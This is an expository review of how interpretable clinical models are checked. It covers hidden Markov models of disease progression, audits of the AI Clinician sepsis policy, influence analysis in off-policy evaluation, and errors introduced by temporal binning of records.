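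*Extracting Expert's Goals* also includes a successful plausibility check. It estimates what clinicians were trying to achieve from the treatments they chose, expressed as a reward for each measurement. A linear model gave lower systolic blood pressure a higher reward, which contradicts the purpose of treating hypotension. A more flexible model, with a separate curve for each measurement, gave low pressure a low reward. Both models are readable, so anyone who knows what the treatments are for can see that the linear one is wrong.

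Sharma and colleagues applied POPCORN's method of estimating policy value and its 3 per cent rule to 5,939 hypotension stays from MIMIC-IV. They replaced the hidden states with 24 observed ones, defined by ranges of MAP, oxygenation, consciousness and creatinine, and allowed four treatments. Unlike Futoma and colleagues, they trained the transition table only for the quality of the resulting decisions, averaged over a range of possible rewards, and not for how well it fits the records. They recommend that clinicians inspect the table for associations that make no sense.

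Their results complicate this advice. In a simulation of chemotherapy, they fitted a linear formula for the drug concentration at the next step. Ordinary fitting correctly gave the time since the start of treatment a coefficient of zero. Training for decisions under a single reward gave it −0.10, and training for a range of rewards gave it +0.13. The positive coefficient, though wrong, helped the policy. It made the model overestimate the concentration late in treatment, so the policy held back further doses when side effects mattered.

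In the hypotension data, too, some learned transitions ran opposite to the averages in the records for patients whose four measurements were all in the healthiest range. Sharma and colleagues explain that the next MAP also depends on the patient's earlier condition, which the table leaves out, and that training favored the transitions most useful for decisions. POPCORN's objective also rewards a good fit, but it permits the same kind of distortion whenever $\lambda$ is above zero, so its curves are partly estimates of blood pressure and partly adjustments that improve the policy. An implausible transition in such a table may be a confounded estimate or a compromise made to improve the policy, and a clinician cannot tell which from the table alone.

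## Disease-progression models checked against medical knowledge

Most researchers who fit HMMs to patient records want to describe a disease, not optimise a treatment policy, so their transition tables don't compromise between the two goals. Some have also gone further than Futoma and colleagues by naming their models' states and comparing them with medical knowledge.

*Identification of disease states associated with coagulopathy in trauma* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2016) models the failure of the blood to clot after severe injury. *A probabilistic disease progression modeling approach and its application* (Sun, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) studies Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disease that gradually impairs movement, thinking and independence. *Discovery of Parkinson's disease states using machine learning and longitudinal data* (Severson, Chahine and colleagues, 2021) studies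 Parkinson's disease. *Latent transition analysis for longitudinal studies of post-acute infection syndromes* (Gusinow, Górska and colleagues, 2026) models symptoms that persist after COVID-19.

| | Trauma | Huntington's | Parkinson's | Post-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,090 | 8,452 | 423 | 5,094 |
| Measurements | 10 clotting measurements | 9 summary scores for movement, thinking and daily function | 82 measures of symptoms | 9 symptoms and 2 quality-of-life scores |
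| Follow-up | Up to 5 days | Yearly visits | Up to 7 years | Up to 24 months |
| States | 6 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| How the researchers chose the number | Lowest BIC among 3 to 8 states | Best fit to held-out patients among 6 to 12 states | Cross-validation | Lowest BIC among 4 to 8 states |

For Huntington's disease, Sun and colleagues chose the number of states using records from 3,126 people with at least four visits. They fitted models to the records of 80 per cent of these people and calculated the probability of the remaining records under each model. They then fitted the nine-state model to the records of all 8,452 people with at least two visits.

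### Naming the states

The trauma model is easy to read because its emission table has only ten averages per state. Two-thirds of patients start in state 0, where the prothrombin time, a standard clotting test, averages 13.9 seconds. In state 3 it averages 18.3 seconds, and factor V, a protein needed for clotting, averages 23, compared with 53 in state 0. Zhang and colleagues describe state 3 as having the longest clotting times and the lowest factor levels. This is slightly wrong, because factor II is lower in states 1 and 2 (61 and 57) than in state 3 (65).

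Clinical experts named the post-COVID states from their emission probabilities. The name "sensorial" fits its state, in which 89 per cent of patients have lost their sense of taste and 81 per cent their sense of smell. The name "respiratory" fits less clearly, because only 43 per cent of patients in that state report breathlessness, and 31 per cent report fatigue. In the "fatigue" state, 85 per cent report fatigue and between 30 and 60 per cent report each of the other symptoms except loss of taste or smell, so breathlessness may be just as common there. This matters because the respiratory state contains over a third of the patients at 24 months, and a clinician who saw only its name would think they were sicker than the table shows.

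Sun and colleagues grouped their states around the diagnosis of Huntington's disease, which doctors make when a patient's abnormal movements are unmistakable. Most patients in states 1 and 2 had not yet been diagnosed, most were diagnosed in states 3 to 5, and most in states 6 to 9 had already been diagnosed. The Parkinson's states differ mainly in tremor, slowness of movement, psychiatric symptoms and how well patients manage daily life.

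A convincing name is weak evidence that a state is real, because the experts chose the names after seeing the numbers, and a doctor can find a name for almost any combination of symptoms. The names would be stronger evidence if the experts had written down beforehand which states they expected, or had picked out the fitted states from a set that included artificial ones.

### What the researchers built in

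Sun and colleagues allowed patients to stay in a state or move forward by one or two states at a time, but never back, because no known treatment slows or reverses Huntington's disease. They therefore set all backward probabilities in the transition table to zero, regardless of the patient records. If a patient's scores improve between visits, the model has to treat the improvement as noise. Because the model assumes that progression is irreversible, its output is not independent evidence that the disease is irreversible.

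In the model, chorea, the jerky movement typical of the disease, gets worse until state 7 and then levels off. This agrees with clinicians' observation that chorea becomes less pronounced in late disease, and the forward-only rule did not guarantee it. The rule also allowed, but did not require, patients to skip states. Skipping within a year was mostly negligible, except from state 3 to 5 and from state 4 to 6, so Sun and colleagues suggest that states 4 and 5 may be alternative routes.

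They also compared the total expected time in states 6, 7 and 8, which is 9.7 years, with a life expectancy of 10 to 15 years after diagnosis. The comparison is loose because many patients are diagnosed in states 3 to 5, and state 9 has no estimated duration because patients cannot leave it. Someone diagnosed at the start of state 5 who passed through every later state would take 15.5 years on average just to reach state 9.

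Pollard, Greetham and colleagues (2024), in *Data-driven Huntington’s disease progression modelling and estimation of societal cost*, built life expectancy into their model. Only about 5 per cent of their patients had a recorded date of death, so an ordinary fit greatly overestimated survival. To correct this, they set an upper limit on the age at death of all other patients, chosen to give an average of 63.9 years, the figure from a Norwegian registry. The model's four living states last 23.6, 17.6, 12.7 and 11.4 years, and their total of 65.3 years is realistic only because of this limit.

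The time from diagnosis to death is a better test because it was not fixed in advance. Pollard and colleagues write that the move from state 2 to state 3 roughly coincides with the onset of movement symptoms. By adding two numbers, a neurologist could see that this leaves 24.1 years until death, and could object that this is well above the 10 to 15 years in the literature that Sun and colleagues cite.

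The Parkinson's model assumes forward-only movement as well, and it also assumes that drugs relieve symptoms without changing the course of the disease. *Mixture of Input-Output Hidden Markov Models for Heterogeneous Disease Progression Modeling* gives the basic formula for the drug effect:

$$y_t \mid x_t=l \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}(\mu_l+v_l\,d_t,\;\Sigma_l).$$

Here $y_t$ is the measurements, $l$ the patient's state, $d_t$ the medication and $v_l$ its effect in that state. The medication shifts the expected measurements and does not appear in the transition table. Suppose a patient in a state with an average symptom score of 40 starts a drug, and the score falls to 30. In this model, the patient is still in the same state and the drug has an effect of −10. In a model that allowed backward moves and ignored drugs, the same scores could mean that the patient had returned to a milder state with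 an average of 30.

Doctors' staging can work in the second way. *Neuronal alpha-Synuclein Disease stage progression over five years* describes a staging system for Parkinson's disease based on functional impairment. Starting medication moved 8 per cent of participants in stage 3 and 41 per cent of those in stage 4 back to an earlier stage. Both accounts are valid because one describes the underlying disease and the other describes how the patient is doing. But the HMM could not have shown that a drug slows the disease.

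IBM Research's *IBM and The Michael J. Fox Foundation use AI to help predict* describes the Parkinson's model as making limited prior assumptions about how patients progress. This is fair for the routes patients took between states, which the researchers discovered, but they assumed the direction of progression. According to NeurologyLive's *Machine Learning Helps Identify Parkinson Disease States, Disability Progression*, no patient moved from state 2 to 3 or from state 4 to 7, and patients who started in state 5 reached state 8 sooner than any others, after a median of 2.75 years in the training group. The state numbers are therefore not a simple scale of severity.

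In the trauma model, patients never return to state 0 after leaving it. Zhang and colleagues report no rule against returning, so this is a finding from the data. It is based on only 502 of the 1,090 patients, because the other 588 had measurements only from the first period after injury and so could not contribute to the transition probabilities.

Gusinow and colleagues allowed transitions between all pairs of states, so the data also determined that patients usually stay in the state they are in six months after infection. But they constrained the model in a less obvious way by combining a patient's age, sex, treatment and other characteristics into a single number, which shifts all the transition probabilities together. Estimating a separate effect of each characteristic on each transition would have taken more than 1,000 parameters. With a single number, one characteristic cannot specifically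 favour lasting fatigue while another favours lasting loss of smell. The data showed that being female, being older and having chronic lung disease all make recovery less likely, but the fact that they push patients towards the same states is partly a result of the model's structure.

### Outcomes left out of the fitting

Evidence for a state is stronger when the state is associated with data that the fitting procedure did not use. Zhang and colleagues compared their states with deaths and discharges within five days of a patient's last measurement. The state with the worst clotting had the highest proportion of deaths.

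| Trauma state | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths as a share of deaths and discharges (%) | 17 | 32 | 38 | 60 | 29 | 33 |

Zhang and colleagues interpret states 4 and 5 as recovery, yet both have a higher death rate than state 0, and state 5 has a slightly higher rate than state 1. They explain that doctors take fewer blood samples from patients who recover quickly, and that some patients die of causes unrelated to clotting. Both explanations are reasonable, but the researchers offered them after seeing the result. They also give percentages without numbers of patients. If the 60 per cent death rate in state 3 came from six deaths among ten patients, a 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 26 to 88 per cent, and the ranking of the states could easily be due to chance.

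Severson and colleagues tested their states against seven outcomes not used in fitting the model. NeurologyLive reports that state 8 accounted for 18 of 19 cases of dementia, 28 of 31 patients with a score above 3 on the Hoehn and Yahr scale of severity, 94 of 169 cases of mild cognitive impairment and 10 of 18 deaths. By year five, 41 per cent of the training group and 58 per cent of the test group had reached state 8. Compared with these baseline rates, dementia cases were strongly concentrated in state 8 (95 per cent) and cases of mild cognitive impairment modestly so (56 per cent).

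Some of these outcomes also overlap with the measurements in the model. The Hoehn and Yahr score depends heavily on balance and walking, and state 8 is one of the two states with the worst balance and gait. A patient with a high score is therefore very unlikely to resemble a typical member of state 1. Death overlaps least with the measurements, and only 56 per cent of deaths occurred in state 8.

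*Prior Distribution Estimation of Monitored Information in the Intensive Care Unit* (Zhao, Nie and colleagues, 2022) fitted a separate two-state HMM to each of 22,290 patients. It compared the states with a rule for circulatory failure based on low mean arterial pressure (MAP), drugs that support the circulation, and lactate. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But MAP was also one of the model's inputs, so the states partly reproduce the rule.

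Zhao and colleagues calculated the AUC only for the 10,406 patients whose records contained both circulatory failure and safe periods. A two-state model will usually also split the record of a patient whose circulation never failed, but those splits did not lower the AUC. Fitting a separate model to each patient also brings back label switching, this time between patients, and a clinician would have to inspect thousands of models. *Decomposing heterogeneity in disease progression speeds and pathways*, which models the nerve disease ALS in 264 patients, uses one emission table for all of them, so each state has the same meaning for every patient.

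### Another group of patients

A model's states can fit the peculiarities of one cohort and still be associated with its outcomes. To help rule this out, researchers can apply the fitted model to a second cohort, or fit a new model to that cohort and check whether similar states appear.

Severson and colleagues applied their states to 610 patients from a separate American programme. State 8 included 65 of the 67 patients with a Hoehn and Yahr score above 3, and 162 of the 219 whose fluctuating symptoms interfered with daily life. The state therefore identifies advanced disease outside the original study, but this does not show that fitting a new model to those 610 patients would produce the same eight states.

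Mosovsky, Saboo and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Access Model for Parkinson's Disease Progression*, fitted a successor to the original model, using ten years of data from 417 patients in the same cohort. They compared the states with biological markers of nerve damage and with brain scans of the dopamine system. These measures are further removed from symptom scores than the outcomes in the 2021 study. Their conference abstract does not report how closely the states matched them.

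Fitting new models of Huntington's disease has produced mixed results. Pollard and colleagues used data from one of the four studies that Sun and colleagues had combined, but found five states, including death, instead of nine. Their model also had a different design. It treated death as a state, did not let patients skip states, and summarised the measurements in two scores instead of nine. With fewer states and scores, it has eight averages for the living states, compared with 81 in the earlier model.

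Despite this, both models show thinking getting worse early, while patients can still manage most daily activities. This order of decline is better supported than either model's number of states. Pollard and colleagues also found five states in both a 2018 release of their data with 16,030 participants and a 2022 release with 25,550. This suggests the number is stable, but the two results aren't independent because the later release contains largely the same people plus new ones.

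*Progression subtypes in Parkinson’s disease* reports a more demanding replication, using a method other than an HMM. It found a fast-progressing and a slow-progressing group in each of three large cohorts. Two broad groups are easier to reproduce than eight detailed states, but a doctor learns less from them about the individual patient.

### Predicting what happens next

Severson and colleagues used each patient's first visit to predict whether he or she would be in the advanced Parkinson's state two years later.

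| | Patients | Actually in the advanced state | Share of these found (%) | Correct predictions (%) | Correct if the prediction is always "no" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test group from the original study | 83 | 24 | 42 | 75 | 71 |
| Separate programme | 610 | 143 | 64 | 81 | 77 |

The model does only slightly better than always predicting "no". In both groups, about four in ten of its positive predictions were wrong. Under the forward-only rule, a patient who starts in state 8 cannot leave it. Three of the 83 test patients started there, so up to three of the ten correct positive predictions in that group may have been automatic.

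A more basic limitation is that the model defines the outcome it predicts. The model infers from the later measurements whether a patient is in the advanced state after two years. The test therefore shows that the early and late inferences are fairly consistent, but not that the model can predict dementia or a fall.

Gusinow and colleagues predicted symptoms that patients reported at later visits, so their target does not depend on the model's hidden states. The average AUC was 0.69 for patients used to fit the model and 0.65 for patients left out. An AUC of 0.65 means that, if one patient has a symptom and another does not, the model gives the first a higher probability 65 per cent of the time. This performance is modest, and all the patients came from the same project, three-quarters of them after a hospital stay.

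The model predicts that women over 60 with persistent symptoms will take 89 months on average to recover, compared with 21 months for men aged 15 to 30 infected in the fourth wave. The study followed patients for only 24 months, so the 89-month estimate depends on the HMM's assumption that the chance of leaving a state stays constant.

The strongest of these checks would be to predict an event that doctors record independently, in patients from another cohort. The Parkinson's study used another cohort and the post-COVID study used an independently recorded event, but neither study's prediction test combined the two. The next strongest check is whether a model refitted on data from elsewhere recovers the same states, followed by whether the states are associated with an outcome left out of the fitting. The weakest is whether a state can be given a plausible medical name. This ranking is based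 on how easily a wrong model could pass each check. Doctors can name an accidental group of patients, but such a group is unlikely to reappear in another country or predict who will develop dementia.

### Why good states do not make treatment advice safe

These studies can show that patients fall into recurring patterns and what usually happens to them next under the care they received. Suppose half the patients in a state receive a drug, and 10 per cent of treated patients and 50 per cent of untreated patients get worse. A model that leaves out treatment would give a 30 per cent chance of getting worse. It would give the same figure if the drug were useless and 30 per cent of both groups got worse. The models would have the same states and pass the same checks in both cases, but a doctor should give the drug only in the first case.

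Zhang and colleagues call state 0 probably the most promising state for intervention because patients leave it so quickly, with only a 16 per cent chance of still being there a day later. But patients could leave quickly whether or not doctors can influence where they go next, and the model cannot distinguish these cases because it includes no treatments.

Pollard and colleagues simulated a hypothetical treatment that delays the move from state 2 to state 3 by ten years, and estimated a saving of about £100,000 per patient. Because the simulation assumes the delay, it can help to decide which drugs would be worth developing, but it cannot show whether an existing drug works.

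The post-COVID model does include treatments, and it estimates that patients who received corticosteroids during the infection were less likely to recover fully. Doctors gave these drugs only to patients with respiratory failure, so confounding by indication is likely, and Gusinow and colleagues warn that the estimate is hard to interpret. The estimate is dangerous because a policy based on it would tend to withhold corticosteroids from patients with respiratory failure. The experts who named the seven states would not have noticed this problem, because they examined the emissions and the drug effect is in the transitions.

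## Clinicians' audits of reinforcement learning for intensive care

A clinician can also judge a treatment system by what it recommends for particular patients. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with the AI Clinician, a system that recommends fluid and vasopressor doses for sepsis. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues reported that the system's treatments had a higher estimated value than those of human clinicians. In a large group of patients outside the training data, mortality was lowest where the actual doses matched the system's. They called its decisions "individualized and clinically interpretable".

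The AI Clinician uses a table of transition probabilities rather than a deep network. It assigns each four-hour window of a patient's record to one of 750 clusters of similar measurements, and the table gives the probability of moving from each cluster to every other under each of 25 treatments. Two end states represent survival and death within 90 days, with rewards of +100 and −100, and a planning algorithm finds the treatment with the highest expected reward in each cluster. Every entry in the table has a stated meaning, so the system is a white box in the same sense as an HMM. But the table has about 14 million entries (750 × 750 × 25), too many for a clinician to read, so clinicians audited the system by working through cases.

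### The dispute over untreated patients

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, started from a result in the original paper by Komorowski and colleagues. In most of the 500 versions of their model that Komorowski and colleagues built, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored higher than the clinicians did. Jeter and colleagues wrote that this result "does not pass the smell test".

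They then rebuilt the system with data from 5,366 patients in MIMIC-III, using one-hour windows, and plotted one patient's blood pressure alongside the doses the clinicians gave and those the rebuilt policy recommended. For much of the time between hours 20 and 35, the policy recommended no treatment while the patient's mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg. An intensivist can object to recommendations shown in such a plot without knowing anything about clusters or transition tables.

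Jeter and colleagues blamed both the evaluation and the reward. When researchers use importance sampling to evaluate a policy that would have withheld aggressive treatment, they give almost no weight to patients who died despite receiving it, although those deaths still count against the clinicians. The reward depends only on survival after 90 days, so training does not directly link a vasopressor to the next blood pressure reading.

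Komorowski and colleagues replied a month later in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They pointed out that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and different patients. All 5,366 of those patients had received both fluids and vasopressors, although deciding whether to start a drug is among the hardest decisions in medicine. They also rejected the plot as "proof-by-example". The patient's real clinicians had tolerated a MAP of 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressors. This is very unusual, so something outside the data probably explained it.

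This reply is fair and applies to plausibility checks in general. A recommendation can look negligent on a blood pressure chart but sensible to someone who knows why the staff were withholding treatment. Komorowski and colleagues also defended their reward on the grounds that treatments that improve blood pressure or urine output in the short term can worsen survival. *POPCORN* rewards blood pressure directly, so that objection applies to it more than to the AI Clinician.

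Their defence against the no-treatment result is only partly convincing. They argue that the no-treatment policy's high score means little because it comes only from untreated patients, who are the healthiest. The AI Clinician recommends more vasopressors than clinicians gave, so its own score cannot come from the same untreated patients. But the patients whose treatment happened to match the AI Clinician's may be unrepresentative in some other way. In the 2018 study of sepsis policies by Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, the few patients whose treatment matched the learned policy had unusually short stays.

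Komorowski and colleagues also acknowledged a limitation that weakens one of their original findings. When they compared mortality with how closely doses matched the AI Clinician's advice, they averaged the difference in dose over each patient's stay. A patient who received a litre of fluid too much and later a litre too little therefore counted as having been treated as the AI Clinician advised.

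The two groups also disagreed about interpretability. Komorowski and colleagues had trained a second model to predict when the AI Clinician would recommend a drug, and ranked the measurements by their importance for that prediction. The top measurements were medically sensible. Jeter and colleagues imagined a policy that copies the doctors but withdraws treatment from patients with many other diseases. The ranking would show that other diseases matter, which sounds reasonable, but not that the policy withdraws treatment from those patients. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the method was meant to find the important factors, but agreed that it does not explain recommendations for individual patients. This limitation is hard to reconcile with calling the decisions "individualized and clinically interpretable".

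### Simulated patients beside real ones

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) avoided the objection about using a different model by replicating the AI Clinician from its published code, with the same version of MIMIC-III and 20,090 admissions. They chose suspicious cases, simulated what the model predicts for them, and compared the simulations with the medical notes.

They chose cases in two ways. To find surprisingly aggressive recommendations, they looked for clusters in which clinicians had given the recommended treatment at most 1 per cent of the time, and found 15. In the one they examined most closely, the measurements were mostly normal, with a slightly raised white blood cell count. Clinicians usually gave these patients no vasopressor and 30 millilitres of fluid over four hours, just enough to keep the drip open. The policy recommended 848 millilitres and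 a vasopressor at 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Clinicians had chosen that treatment in six of the cluster's 632 occurrences in the training data.

Ji and colleagues looked for surprisingly good outcomes by simulating five courses for each test patient and comparing predicted survival with actual survival. They then examined patients whose cluster at the start of the record had the largest average difference.

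Each simulated course, or roll-out, starts from a real patient's cluster. The program takes a treatment from the policy and draws the next cluster at random, using the probabilities in the transition table for that treatment. It repeats this until the simulated patient reaches survival or death, or 20 steps have passed. It then plots each cluster's typical measurements as a chart of blood pressure, heart rate and other variables, which a clinician can read beside the patient's real chart.

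One patient in the audit by Ji and colleagues had undergone coronary bypass surgery. Twenty hours into her stay in intensive care, she was recovering well, and her clinicians had greatly reduced or stopped her fluids and vasopressors. The policy recommended restarting both at higher doses, which could have harmed her because an earlier scan had shown signs of fluid in her lungs. Her clinicians later gave her drugs to remove excess fluid, and she went home in good condition five days after the operation.

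The roll-outs for this patient were also implausible. In two of the five, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving vasopressors, and in most of them she was still on the drugs when she left. Staff take real patients off vasopressors and monitor them for a while before they leave. Vasopressors act within half an hour, as her real chart showed, but her simulated blood pressure hardly changed in the four-hour step after a dose. In one roll-out she received a high dose between hours 32 and 36, but her pressure did not rise until hours 40 to 44.

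The other patient had collapsed and was later found to have advanced lung cancer. His doctors and family eventually agreed to stop aggressive treatment, and he died. All five roll-outs predicted that he would survive for 90 days if he received limited amounts of fluid and vasopressors. This isn't credible, since neither treats cancer. The model had no information about the cancer. Its reward was also wrong for this patient once the goal of his care changed from survival to comfort.

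A clinician could have spotted the problem in the bypass patient's case without any roll-outs, by reading the cluster's typical measurements beside the recommendation. But the clinician would have had to know which of the 750 clusters to read. Ji and colleagues' selection rule picks them out, and it would work equally well for a deep policy, as long as the researchers can count how often clinicians chose the policy's recommendations for similar patients.

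### From two patients to the whole dataset

Two patients chosen as extreme cases cannot show how common a fault is, so Ji and colleagues used them to form questions, which they then investigated in the full data. One question was why the model discharged patients who were still on vasopressors. A "large" dose here means one in the upper half of all non-zero doses.

| Group of patients who survived 90 days | On a vasopressor at the end (%) | On a large dose at the end (%) |
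|---|---|---|
| Real patients whose records ended with discharge | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| Real patients whose records were cut off | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Simulated patients | 52.8 | 31.2 |

The gap between 52.8 and 4.9 per cent has more than one cause. The simulated patients followed the learned policy, which recommends vasopressors more often than clinicians gave them, so more patients would be on the drugs at any moment. But a realistic model would keep such patients in intensive care until they no longer needed the drugs. Ji and colleagues suspect that the four-hour windows are partly responsible. The data list the highest dose in each window, so a patient who came off a vasopressor early in the last window still appears to leave intensive care on the drug.

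The model also discharged patients too early, and Ji and colleagues traced this to how the original code handled long stays. The code kept at most 20 four-hour steps per patient. If a patient was still in intensive care after that, the code added an artificial final step to the "survived" or "died" state, depending on whether the patient died within 90 days. The model therefore treated the end of the record as the end of the stay.

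A simplified example shows why this matters. Suppose 100 patients all stay in intensive care for the full 20 steps. The code adds 100 endings to 2,000 patient-steps, so the estimated chance of leaving is 5 per cent per step. The transition table has no clock, so it applies this 5 per cent from the beginning. In a simulation,

$$1-0.95^{19}\approx 0.62,$$

or 62 per cent of patients, would leave before step 20, although none of the real patients did. Yet the average simulated stay would be 1/0.05 = 20 steps, exactly the length of the real records.

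Jeter and colleagues had asked for evidence that the transition table fitted the data. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues described 2.5 million simulated patient courses, in 1,000 batches of 2,500. The simulated mortality was 22.47 per cent, against 22.5 per cent in the data, and the average length was 14.51 steps, against 14.42. They called these results "very accurate". Ji and colleagues compared the whole distribution of lengths rather than just the average. The real lengths formed a rough bell shape, while the simulated ones were most often short, with longer courses steadily rarer.

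There are already signs of this problem in the reply's figures. The standard deviation was 3.75 steps for the real records and 0.23 for the simulations. If 0.23 describes the variation between batch averages, which seems likely, then the standard deviation across individual simulated stays was about $0.23\times\sqrt{2500}=11.5$ steps, three times that of the real stays.

The unusually high vasopressor doses seem to come from small samples. In the bypass patient's cluster, all six patients who had received the recommended treatment survived, compared with 148 of the 161 (92 per cent) who had received the most common treatment. The model therefore ranks the rare treatment higher. But if the survival rate were 92 per cent for both treatments, all six patients would still survive about 60 per cent of the time.

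Ji and colleagues found similar cases in the 100 clusters with the rarest recommendations, which account for 26 per cent of the training data. Clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment 1.5 per cent of the time, or about six times per cluster. Their most common choice included no vasopressor in 99 of these clusters, but the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 of the 100, and a large dose in 49.

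The original system's safeguard against rare treatments excluded only those that clinicians had given fewer than five times in a cluster. Komorowski and colleagues wrote in their reply that the AI Clinician does not suggest decisions that doctors almost never made. As evidence, they reported that clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5 per cent of the time in 513 of the 750 clusters, which leaves 237 in which they had not. The 3 per cent rule in *POPCORN* is stricter in large groups of similar patients. It would have required 19 precedents out of 632 in the bypass patient's cluster, and so would have ruled the treatment out.

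Ji and colleagues say their method works for any model that can simulate patients, including neural networks and models with hidden states, such as *POPCORN*. A deep Q-network can't simulate patients by itself, but researchers could combine its policy with a separate model of how patients respond. Automated tests can also look for implausible responses. In a study presented at the American Medical Informatics Association, for example, one sepsis model lowered its recommended vasopressor doses as lactate rose.

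### Single readings that change an evaluation

Clinicians can also examine the records behind a policy's estimated value. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to find the records that most affect that estimate, so that an expert needs to look at only a few.

A transition is one step in a patient's record: the patient's condition, the treatment, the reward and the condition that followed. The influence of transition $j$ is the relative change in the policy's estimated value when that transition is left out:

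$$\tilde I_j=\frac{|\hat v_{-j}-\hat v|}{|\hat v|}.$$

Here $\hat v$ is the estimate from all the data and $\hat v_{-j}$ is the estimate without transition $j$. Gottesman and colleagues flagged every transition with an influence above 5 per cent. Repeating the evaluation thousands of times would be slow, so they derived formulas that give the exact influence for several common methods.

They used fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates the value of a treatment from similar moments in other patients' records. Suppose four patients in similar condition received the same treatment, and their total later rewards were −1, −1, −1 and −9. The average is −3, but without the last patient it is −1, a change of 67 per cent. With 99 patients at −1 and one at −9, leaving out the last would change the average by only 7 per cent. A transition therefore tends to have more influence when there are few others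 like it. It also affects the estimates for earlier moments, because the value of each moment depends on those that follow.

The same calculation works for importance sampling, with whole patient stays instead of single transitions. Suppose one of ten patients has a weight of 91 and the others have a weight of 1 each. If the first patient's outcome is 1 and the others average 0.5, the estimated value is 0.955. Removing the first patient lowers it to 0.5, so that patient has an influence of 48 per cent. The effective sample size would also reveal the imbalance, but influence analysis identifies the patient whose record needs checking.

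Gottesman and colleagues tested the method on simulated cancer patients, for whom they knew the true value of the policy. With enough data, the method flagged nothing and the estimate was within 1 per cent of the truth. When the data contained extreme outliers, the transitions it flagged were those outliers, and the estimate was off by 23 per cent. In another case, it flagged transitions that were typical of the patients, and the estimate was off by 8 per cent. A flagged record can therefore be correct, so an expert has to decide whether it is representative.

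They then applied the method to hypotension, using 346 stays from MIMIC-III with 6,863 transitions. The policy recommended the most common treatment among the 50 most similar moments in a separate set of patients. The method flagged six transitions, and an intensivist reviewed each one along with what happened just before and after it.

One of the six transitions changed the estimated value by 29 per cent. A patient's blood pressure had apparently dropped to a dangerous level, but nobody had treated it. The patient was awake and alert, with normal urine output and stable blood pressure before and after. The intensivist concluded that the reading was either a measurement error or a brief, clinically unimportant drop. After the researchers replaced it with the patient's last normal value, 80 mmHg, the transition was no longer influential. One bad reading could have such a large effect partly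 because the researchers described each moment by the lowest blood pressure since the last treatment decision, so a single false low value replaced all the normal ones.

In another flagged transition, the patient's level of consciousness fell suddenly and blood pressure worsened, but treatment appeared only in the next time step. The intensivist attributed this delay to a wrong time in the record. After the researchers moved two fluid treatments one step earlier, the transition was no longer highly influential.

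Both corrections are reasonable, but they show a risk of relying on plausibility. The intensivist assumed that competent staff would have treated a deteriorating patient promptly. If the treatment really was late, the correction removed a true case of delayed care from the data. The disappearance of the influence does not prove the correction was right, because making an unusual record look more typical usually reduces its influence. A nurse's note or an infusion pump log would be better evidence.

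Because the method reviews the evaluation and needs no access to the policy's internals, researchers could use it in the same way for an HMM's policy and a deep network's. It finds only errors that individually have a large effect. If thousands of treatment times are wrong in the same direction, leaving out any one of them will change very little.

### When treatment appears to come before its cause

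Most systems divide the hospital record into fixed time windows, a step called binning or temporal resampling, which can introduce systematic timing errors even if every recorded time is correct. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) reviewed 50 studies of treatment policies learned from health records and found that 43 had used resampled data. Only three of the 50 had tested their policies in a prospective trial with patients.

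Suppose a patient has a MAP of 75 mmHg from 4 to 9 o'clock. It then falls to 50, a doctor gives a vasopressor, and by half past nine it is back up to 72, where it stays until noon. With four-hour windows starting at 4 and 8 o'clock, the average MAP is 75 in the first window and

$$\frac{1\times 75+0.5\times 50+2.5\times 72}{4}=70$$

in the second. The fall to 50 has disappeared from the data.

Researchers then have to decide which blood pressure the doctor was responding to. If they use the average from the same window, the doctor seems to have given a vasopressor to a patient with a normal MAP of 70. Jeter and colleagues warned that the AI Clinician could learn from such records to give vasopressors to patients who don't need them. Using that average also means that the description of the patient before treatment includes information from after it, an error known as look-ahead bias.

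To avoid look-ahead bias, researchers can use the average from the previous window. A patient whose MAP fell to 50 mmHg, and then rose to 72 after a vasopressor, may then appear in the data with a MAP of 75 before the drug and 70 after it. The drug seems to have lowered the pressure by 5 mmHg because the fall that led to the treatment is recorded as if it came afterwards.

Frost and colleagues measured how often this reversal occurs in insulin treatment, using data from 12,238 intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV who received continuous insulin infusions. They looked for high glucose readings followed by an increase in insulin, and low readings followed by a decrease. Even though they took measurements from the previous window, as experts recommend, the reading and the insulin change fell into the same window in more than 70 per cent of cases, which reversed their order. Longer windows made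 the problem worse.

The figure is so high because insulin was usually increased soon after a high glucose reading, with a median delay of 14 minutes. If a one-hour window starts at a random time, two events 14 minutes apart fall into the same window 46/60, or 77 per cent, of the time. With a four-hour window, they do so 94 per cent of the time. One-hour steps, which *POPCORN* uses, therefore protect less than they seem to when doctors respond within minutes.

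Frost and colleagues also tested the consequences in a simulated trial with 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. They modified an established simulator so that insulin decisions came at irregular intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. They generated the training data using a moderately skilled learned policy in place of a clinician. They then trained three algorithms on the original data and on resampled versions, and tested the resulting policies on virtual patients who were not in the training data.

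With the original timings, the two algorithms that try to improve on the clinician did so. With four-hour windows, all three algorithms did worse than the clinician, and up to 60 per cent worse than when they were trained on the original timings. The usual check, fitted Q-evaluation, did not reveal this. It was reasonably accurate on the original data, but on the data with two-hour or four-hour windows it predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the clinician's, although the policies only matched the clinician or did worse. Training and evaluation used the same distorted records, so a policy that exploited the distortions looked good in both.

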